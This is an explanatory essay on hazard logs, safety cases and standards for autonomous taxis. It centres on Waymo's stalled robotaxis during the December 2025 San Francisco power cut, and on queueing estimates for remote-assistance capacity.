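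Suppose someone at the taxi service imagines a power cut that darkens the traffic lights in a third of the city. The taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But half the time the software isn't sure that the light is really off, so the taxi waits while remote staff check. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Taxis stand still at junctions for many minutes |
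| Cause | Power cut makes hundreds of taxis ask for help at once |
| Possible losses | Ambulance arrives late, or another car hits a stopped taxi |
| Existing safeguard | Remote staff, who normally answer within seconds |
| Owner | Head of remote operations |
| Status | Open |

The team then has to decide how severe the hazard is. One taxi waiting two minutes at a dark light is a nuisance, and a team that rates one taxi at a time will give it a low severity. In a power cut, though, many taxis stop together, and how many depends on the queue for remote help. Let N be the number of taxis in the blackout, c the number of staff, s the minutes each request takes, and D the minutes a taxi drives between requests. Staff who are fully busy answer c/s requests a minute, and the taxis make N/(D + W), where W is the wait including the answer. Setting the two equal gives

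W = N · s/c − D

If a taxi meets a dark traffic light every 10 minutes and asks staff about half of them, D is 20 minutes. With 800 taxis, ten staff and half a minute per request, W is 800 × 0.5/10 − 20, or 20 minutes, so half the taxis are standing still at any moment. With 200 taxis the result is negative, so staff keep up and hardly any queue forms. An operator whose service had handled several small power cuts could easily conclude that the safeguard works. The team gives the hazard the highest severity because 400 stopped taxis could well delay an ambulance.

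Doubling the staff would remove the queue, but the extra ten people would have little to do on most days. A cheaper design change lets the operator mark the blackout on the fleet's map. Inside the marked area, the software treats dark traffic lights as expected and sends staff a request about one in ten of them instead of half. The 800 taxis then make eight requests a minute, and the staff can answer 20. This change creates a new hazard, because a taxi may drive on when staff would have told it to wait. The team records this hazard as a separate entry.

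Somebody might mark the blackout late, so the team also limits the operational design domain. To keep the wait under a minute without the marking, N can be at most c(D + 1)/s = 10 × 21/0.5 = 420 taxis. Above that number, the service stops taking trips in the area and sends the extra cars to park.

The team simulates 800 taxis sending requests to a real shift of remote staff, because a test with one taxi at one dark traffic light would miss the problem. It then repeats the exercise with half the staff cut off by a power failure in their own building.

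The result becomes evidence in the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim might be that no taxi waits at a junction for more than a minute for remote help during a power cut affecting up to a third of the city. This claim depends on several assumptions, including that a request takes 30 seconds. A field monitor checks that assumption every day by recording how long requests take. If the time rises to 45 seconds, the limit has to fall from 420 taxis to 280.

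### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

On 20 December, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions across the city. The timeline combines Waymo's (2026) account to California's Public Utilities Commission with the mayor's text messages, described in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Traffic lights begin to fail, and taxis cross them without notable trouble |
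| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and staff answer more slowly |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a taxi is blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service |
| 8:24 pm | Chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

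The invented power cut copies this mechanism, so the resemblance doesn't show that a hazard log would have caught it. But city officials had raised part of the problem in advance. According to Fortune (2025), San Francisco's transport and fire chiefs flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis standing still and blocking traffic in the months before the state approved the service.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which were ordinary traffic delays. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The remainder is consistent with the figure from SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. SFCTA also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which must mean stops. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the basic rule for dark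 lights mostly worked.

At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. That is roughly one car for every 530 stops. At the same rate, 400 stops would have a 53% chance of hindering at least one emergency crew, a risk that would be missed by rating the severity of a single stop.

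The arrangements for clearing stalled cars also failed. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its response to hotline calls. This was a common-cause failure, since one power cut both stalled the taxis and weakened the safeguard for removing them.

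Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. The queue formula gives the same pattern, but nobody outside Waymo can check how well it fits. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

### What changed afterwards

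Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Both measures are sensible and closely resemble the changes in the invented log.

Asking less often means staff catch fewer mistakes. If they would have caught one mistaken crossing in 10,000, dropping the check from 7,000 crossings lets through 0.7 mistakes on average. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often staff used to answer no, and on how the harm from a mistaken crossing compares with the harm from a late ambulance.

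Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety issue for the new rules to address. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman disagreed, arguing that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wanted the federal government to require backup remote operations. Koopman's demand is reasonable because an earthquake could cause the same surge of requests while also blocking roads and knocking out the phone network.

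California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the state adopted in April 2026. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The department doesn't present the rules as a response to the blackout, and some of them implement an earlier state law.

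The rules also require a structured safety case, 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one. Ten taxis each driving 200 miles a day would finish one phase in 25 days. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a death give an upper bound on the death rate of 6 per 100,000 miles, more than 5,000 times the rate for human drivers.

### What the standards require

The car industry's ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but the taxis in a blackout may not have any. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because the specification is inadequate, as with the truck carrying traffic lights, or because a working component doesn't perform well enough, as when vision software misses a pedestrian at dusk. The 2022 edition is still current, though a revision had reached the working draft stage at ISO by July 2026.

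Engineers who follow the standard divide scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Taxi meets one dark light while remote staff are free | Low sun shines into the camera |
| Unknown | Oddities that nobody listed and that do no harm | Truck carries traffic lights, before anyone has thought of it |

Engineers shrink the known hazardous area by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They shrink the unknown hazardous area by looking for new scenarios and testing in varied conditions, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. When they discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from the unknown area to the known one, and when they deal with it, it moves out of the hazardous area.

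A scenario can also go from manageable to hazardous without anyone noticing. A dark traffic light was a known and manageable scenario when Waymo had few cars, but it became hazardous when hundreds of cars met dark lights at the same time. A team that sorts scenarios only once, for a single car, will leave this one in the wrong cell.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products now in its third edition (2023), is built around the safety case. It lists many topics that a company must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark or number of test miles. Companies must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds in use. The taxi service's record of how long requests take would be one.

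ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two ISO standards to AI components in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), a step short of a full international standard. The specification covers, among other things, how developers specify and check training data and how they argue that a learned component is safe. For the blackout, a team would have to decide what the vision software's data should contain, such as dark signals at night, in rain and behind glare.

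Aviation guidance on AI was still in development in 2026. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published detailed draft guidance on trustworthy AI for comment in November 2025. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have spent several years on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft. Aviation engineers traditionally trace each piece of software back to a written requirement, but they can't do this for the weights of a neural network.

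Autonomous road vehicles got their first worldwide rules in June 2026. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognize each other's approvals. Countries with other systems, such as Canada, have to write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law before it is binding there.

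According to UN News (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system, and their simulators must meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must combine virtual, track and road tests, document a safety case, and keep monitoring and reporting after release. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on these processes than on fixed pass/fail tests. This approach suits rare failures because a fixed list of tests covers only failures that the drafters thought of. It also depends heavily on auditors being able to recognize a weak safety case.

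The driving system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This benchmark works well for one car at a traffic light that has lost power. It is harder to apply to a blackout, when many automated cars may stop and wait for the same remote support office to respond, because human drivers don't fail together in this way.

### Doubt about hazards that nobody has found

No company can honestly claim in a safety case that it has found every hazard. Practitioners at the carmaker that Song and colleagues studied raised the related problem of reusing safety evidence when the software keeps changing, and rated it 3.8 out of 5.

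Safety engineers call a reason why a claim might be false a "defeater". For the one-minute claim, a defeater might be that the power cut also takes down the phone network, or that a flood causes the same surge of requests when no light is dark. The engineers answer each defeater with evidence or mark it as unresolved, so that whoever approves the service knows what they are accepting. But a team that missed a hazard may also fail to think of the defeater.

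The argument can therefore also cover the search itself, including who looked, which methods they used, how far the lists of separate teams overlapped, and how often the taxis still fail in a new way. This evidence can justify more searching, but it only weakly supports stopping, as the overlap formula showed.

Some doubt can go into the numbers, as with the fivefold margin for unknown risks at the railway crossing. If the service may cause at most one serious accident in 10 million trips, the same margin limits the hazards in the log to one in 50 million. Confidence needs similar care. If engineers are 99% sure that the accident rate is below one in a million trips, but a missed hazard could make it one in 1,000, the expected rate could be

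0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 times the figure they would like to quote. Nearly all of it comes from the 1%. More tests of the known hazards would barely change the result, while limiting the number of taxis would at least limit the harm.

### Near misses and the last accident

A near miss could have led to a loss but didn't. In precursor analysis, engineers estimate how likely each near miss was to end badly, given the safeguards that were still working. American nuclear regulators have examined reactor incidents in this way since 1979. A year's figures for the taxi service might look like this (all invented):

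| Near miss | Times last year | Chance of a loss each time | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi stops at a dark junction for over two minutes | 100 | 1 in 500 | 0.2 |
| Taxi strays onto a freeway and stops in a lane | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.1 |
| Taxi stops on railway tracks | 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.02 |

The sum is 0.32 losses a year, or about one every three years. Although no loss has happened yet, the operator can base this estimate on 104 events. The chances in the third column are still partly judgement, and events count only if somebody recognizes them as near misses. For example, the first four vehicles got safely past the Waymo car stranded near the Golden Gate Bridge, so there was no crash to report.

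California's new rules help because they require companies to report immobilized cars, system failures and hard braking as well as collisions. Stoppages are still hard to count. The state's utilities commission defines a stoppage as a car that can't proceed for two minutes without outside help, but Waymo points out that without an expert review of each stop, it isn't always clear whether the car needed that help. Waymo normally treats its stoppage figures as confidential, though it made an exception for the blackout. Confidentiality can protect a company's business, but it keeps other operators from learning from its near misses.

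In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others since 1976, and it publishes them without names. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm from AI systems in many fields, largely from the press. It is useful for suggesting hazards to analyse but a poor basis for estimating how often failures occur, because journalists seldom hear about failures that hurt nobody.

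Records of past failures can also narrow what a company prepares for. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but then had to pause service in Atlanta when a car again drove into a flooded street, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on November 18, and Waymo cars blocked traffic at a junction beside the Panhandle and on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo cars had also blocked traffic in the city during the blackout eleven months earlier.

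The floods show the limits of a fix tied to one cause, though they don't show that the blackout fixes failed. Waymo's alert responds to requests about dead traffic lights, so a surge of requests about deep water would not necessarily trigger it. An alert based on the length of the queue of requests would cover both, as well as surges caused by smoke, a marathon or an earthquake.

Waymo acted earlier the next time, suspending service at 4 am on November 23 before another storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Limiting the operational design domain based on a forecast works for storms, which meteorologists can predict, but not for substation fires.

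### Taxis that check their own plans

Engineers can't write a rule for every surge, so some researchers want AI systems to look for risks to their own plans. One example is the test Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer proposed, which compares the risks a planner identifies with those it mitigates. A taxi with this ability would detect that its plan to cross a dark junction depends on remote staff answering quickly. If the current wait were ten minutes, it could choose a route with fewer lights or park before the junction.

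A plan that is sensible for one taxi can be harmful if every taxi adopts it. If 300 cars avoid dark traffic lights by taking the same side street, they will block it. In San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately. The part of the system that looks ahead would therefore have to consider the whole fleet.

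Such a planner can only consider risks that its model of the world includes. If the model leaves out power supplies, the planner won't predict that lights can fail together. Under the UN rules, a driving system can't rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time, so a taxi could predict risks while driving but would need a tested update to account for a new kind of risk.

### General-purpose AI and the cost of the work

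Developers of general-purpose AI use only some of these methods. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that most AI safety work concentrates on the model, through benchmarks, training against malicious inputs, filters and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The paper treats these as component checks that are necessary but can't establish that the whole system is safe. Its description of red teaming as a search for known failure modes is a little unfair, since good testers also find new ones. But a red team that examines only the model would miss problems elsewhere in the system, such as a 53-minute queue on the hotline for reporting the model's failures.

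The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more of developers who sign it. Signing is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, and the code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories have to identify serious risks through a structured process, develop scenarios for them, estimate their likelihood and severity, and define in advance what level of risk they will accept. They also have to monitor models after release and report serious incidents, with an initial report due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten days for a death. The code doesn't prescribe HAZOP, STPA or any other technique, so two developers can both comply even if the quality of their searches for risks is very different.

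For the taxi service, the analysis costs the least. Six people working for three weeks at $4,000 each per week would cost $72,000, and Google also measured its STPA analyses in engineer-weeks. Keeping the log up to date costs more. If it has 300 entries and each takes an hour to review for each of 12 software releases a year, the reviews would take 3,600 hours a year, or about two full-time engineers. Acting on the findings can cost far more. Keeping ten extra remote staff on duty around the clock at $30 an hour each would cost $2.6 million a year, so the team preferred to mark the blackout on the map.

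These figures are invented, and the balance would differ elsewhere, but they suggest why a company might pay for an analysis and then leave unresolved the findings that are most expensive to fix.

### Known hazards that nobody deals with

Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters such as Challenger and Bhopal were not freak accidents, because people inside the organizations knew of the hazards but social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting. At NASA, knowledge of the booster seals was scattered across teams and contractors. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people there came to accept warning signs as normal.

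A company can use old evidence to avoid new safety work, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Boeing added a flight-control subsystem to the aircraft and, under business pressure, suppressed many of the related safety activities. It told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence. The 737 MAX version had important differences, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A taxi operator would make a similar mistake if it cited its smooth record in small power cuts as evidence that it could handle a large one.

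Hindsight makes this pattern look clearer than it was. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find someone who warned about it, but they don't count the warnings about accidents that never happened. A manager with 300 open entries can't treat each one as a warning of another Challenger disaster. Comparing how organizations with good and bad safety records handled similar warnings would be more informative.

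Kroll and colleagues recommend senior posts for safety staff, traceable responsibilities, honest reviews after near misses, and rewards for people who are relentlessly critical. The log can support these practices if every entry has an owner and a deadline, and if only someone senior enough to stop the service can accept a severe risk without fixing it. The log should also accept entries from outsiders such as San Francisco's fire department, which had no say in Waymo's design but whose crews could get stuck behind a stalled car.

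A hazard can persist even after a company has publicly acknowledged it. Waymo suspended freeway trips because of construction sites. Six months later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because of incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in every state.
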